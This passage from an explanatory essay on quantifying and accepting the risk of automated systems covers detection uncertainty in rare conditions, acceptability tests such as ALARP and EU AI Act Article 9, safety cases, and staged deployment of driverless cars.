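The overall figure looks extremely certain, but it is no use for judging how safe a pedestrian is in fog. Weighting each situation by how common it is gives the same 65.3 percent, but with 21 times the uncertainty, because the result now reflects how little data there is for the rare situations.

Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn as a condition that calls for restricting the car or collecting more data. The 22 people are already enough to suggest a real weakness. If each counts as a separate trial, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 8 to 45 percent, entirely below the clear-day rate. The main reservation is that several of the 22 may have appeared in the same picture, so they may not be separate trials.

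The method soon becomes impractical as engineers distinguish more situations. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in every one would take about 177 million trials without a failure, divided equally among the situations even though some are much rarer than others. Engineers therefore have to choose which distinctions matter, and the detector may fail on one they left out, such as dark clothing at night, an example from Herd and colleagues. Their count also gives the same weight to missing a distant, half-hidden person as to missing one directly in front of the car.

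### Hazards nobody has listed

A fault tree or a set of situations covers only the hazards somebody thought of. Running the whole system in the real world exposes it to hazards whether or not anyone has listed them. If it runs for a million hours without harm, the 3/n limit covers unlisted hazards too, provided the future resembles those million hours.

That proviso often fails. The National Academies describe roads, hospitals and similar places as open worlds, where a system meets new objects, vehicles or diseases even when it stays within its stated conditions. Pedestrians may change their habits once the machines are common, and an attacker may look for a weakness that would never show up in ordinary traffic.

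In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate how much remains unseen, which he credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next event is of a kind never seen before is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If a fleet has logged 10,000 near misses and 40 of them were the only one of their kind, the chance that the next near miss will be of a new kind is about 1 in 250. This method estimates how often new kinds will occur, but not how severe they will be. A company can also lower the estimate by sorting its near misses into broader categories.

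### When nobody can show the number

For the most demanding targets, certifiers rely on the quality of the engineering. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of safety software, but also states that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Littlewood and Strigini accept the standard's strict development practices as a reasonable way to build good software, but object that nobody has collected much evidence on how reliable the resulting software is. Their unkind summary of an aviation guideline's position is that the target failure rate is very low and nobody can prove that a system meets it, so the authorities adopt some other, insufficient method.

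Some respected engineers would stop using probabilities for software altogether, because they believe probabilities tempt people to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the disagreement over which practices work best is itself a disagreement about how often systems will fail. They want every claim to include a level of confidence, even if that level is embarrassingly low. If the evidence falls short, the options are to keep the system out of service or to openly accept a less demanding target, at least at first. They regard this choice as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

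### Tests of acceptable risk

Several tests are in use, and they can give different answers about the same machine.

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers call the result ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Since a court case in 1949, this has meant that an employer must add a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, also suggests a maximum risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk for the wider good. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable.

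Carmakers more often use "absence of unreasonable risk" as the criterion. Salako and Muhammad outline what each of the relevant standards covers. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faulty electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough, such as a camera model that misses a person in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both for AI. What counts as unreasonable depends on what society will tolerate. These standards give no general number for that, so a company has to propose its own criteria and defend them.

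A third test compares the machine with what it replaces. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list versions of this test in rail transport, where a new system should be at least as safe overall as the old one, and in US medical regulation, where a device can qualify by being substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For cars, the standard depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses "careful and competent human drivers" rather than average ones. If such drivers had half the average death rate, the 275 million miles would become 550 million. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

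United Nations Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It forbids them to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", rather than limiting their average collision rate. A regulator can test this in chosen scenarios without billions of miles of driving, but someone has to decide which collisions were foreseeable.

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to add safeguards for those it cannot eliminate. The residual risk from each hazard, and the total, must then be "judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no numerical limit, and the provider makes the first judgement. The provider must also test the system against thresholds it chose in advance and consider the effects on children and other vulnerable groups.

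A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). Cars, aircraft and railways have their own EU legislation, so Article 9 does not apply to them directly.

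| Test | What the developer has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | Any further safeguard would cost grossly more than it is worth | Estimating how much risk each safeguard removes |
| No unreasonable risk | Society would tolerate what remains | No agreed number |
| As good as people or the older system | The machine does no more harm than they do | Rare harms take too long to count, and someone has to choose the comparison |
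| Judged acceptable (Article 9) | It has assessed each hazard and the total, and finds them acceptable | The developer has an interest in the answer |
| A fixed limit | The failure rate is below, say, one in a billion hours | Often impossible to demonstrate |

Suppose human guards used to trap 2 in every 10,000 people who stood in the doorway. The automatic door traps 1.1 in 10,000, so it passes a comparison with the guards. It probably fails the ALARP test, because an interlock on the override would cut the figure to about 0.1, and the railway would have to show that the interlock was grossly too expensive. For wheelchair users whom the model never detects, the risk is 11 in 10,000. If the guards saw wheelchair users as well as they saw anyone else, the automatic door is more than five times as dangerous to these users as the guards were.

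### The safety case and the person who signs

In a safety case, a developer argues that a system passes the chosen test. For the door, the main claim might be that it traps fewer than 2 in 10,000 of the people who stand in it. Supporting claims would cover the vision model, the operators and the sensor, with the sensor's 3,000 tests as evidence. The developer then has to explain why these claims together establish the main one, for instance why the model and the sensor will not fail together, and state assumptions such as adequate light.

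*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Developers should start a safety case when design begins and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. The US standard UL 4600 applies safety cases to driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, and its third edition, from 2023, added trucks.

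The familiar failure is "paper safety", a document written to confirm a decision already taken. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the aircraft's safety case, finished in 2005, had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, which made them less inclined to look for dangers.

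Feakins and colleagues warn that developers of advanced AI could unintentionally make the same mistake. Many proposed safety cases for such systems begin after training and argue that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. They point out that an aircraft maker relies on design decisions throughout development as well as on test flights without a crash. They also criticize a published outline in which a claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Their objection is reasonable, but it is harder to act on for a trained model, because developers understand much less than aircraft makers do about how each design decision affects behaviour.

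Someone also has to accept the remaining risk. Under the US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, a programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, but the most senior acquisition official in that service must accept a high one. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, responsible for how the car drives. Naming a risk owner helps only if that owner has the power to spend money or stop the operation, because otherwise the machine keeps running even after engineers have recorded a hazard and everyone knows about it.

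### Deciding for people who did not choose

The person who formally accepts a remaining risk is rarely the person exposed to it. A passenger can sometimes choose a different train, but a pedestrian can't choose which cars drive past. No one can get consent from everyone on a public street, and giving each person a veto would rule out human driving too.

Developers can reasonably claim a large part in the decision because they know the system best and can correct it fastest, but they also profit from a favourable decision. A regulator knows less about the system but answers to the public, including people who gain nothing from the machine. The British limits reflect this by allowing a tenth as much risk for members of the public as for workers, who are paid. Supporters of early deployment answer that nobody chose the risk from drunk or tired drivers either, so a regulator who delays a safer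 car also imposes a risk on people without asking them.

That reply is convincing when the new system is safer for everyone, but much weaker when total harm falls and one group is harmed more, as the wheelchair users are at the door. A company that reports only averages cannot show which case applies. The most useful evidence would be harm rates, with confidence limits, for the groups whose risk is most likely to differ from the average, based on data that outsiders can check. If a group is too small to provide such rates, the company would have to test the system directly, with members of that group helping to choose the tests.

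Surveys can show how much risk people would tolerate, but not whose view should prevail when they disagree. In one survey cited by He and colleagues, half of the respondents would accept driverless cars at a crash rate of 5 in 10 million per head of population, and the other half would not. It would be more informative to ask people separately about risks to themselves and to others, and to give them the uncertainty along with the risk estimate.

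Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, governments and consumers share liability, under rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Salako and Muhammad describe research on a staged version, where each period of safe operation justifies a somewhat larger next step. Littlewood and Strigini supply a formula that shows how slow this could be. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for a distance m without failure has a chance of

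m/(m + t)

of running a further distance t without one. A regulator who wants a 90 percent chance of getting through each stage without a death can therefore allow only a ninth of the existing mileage at a time. Starting from 10 million miles, it would take about 32 stages to reach 275 million, and the chance of getting there without a death would be only about 4 percent. A car ten times as safe as human drivers would have about a 75 percent chance, which still leaves one in four such cars with a death on its record. The regulator and the company would do well to agree before the first stage what a death would mean, and who has the power to stop the cars.
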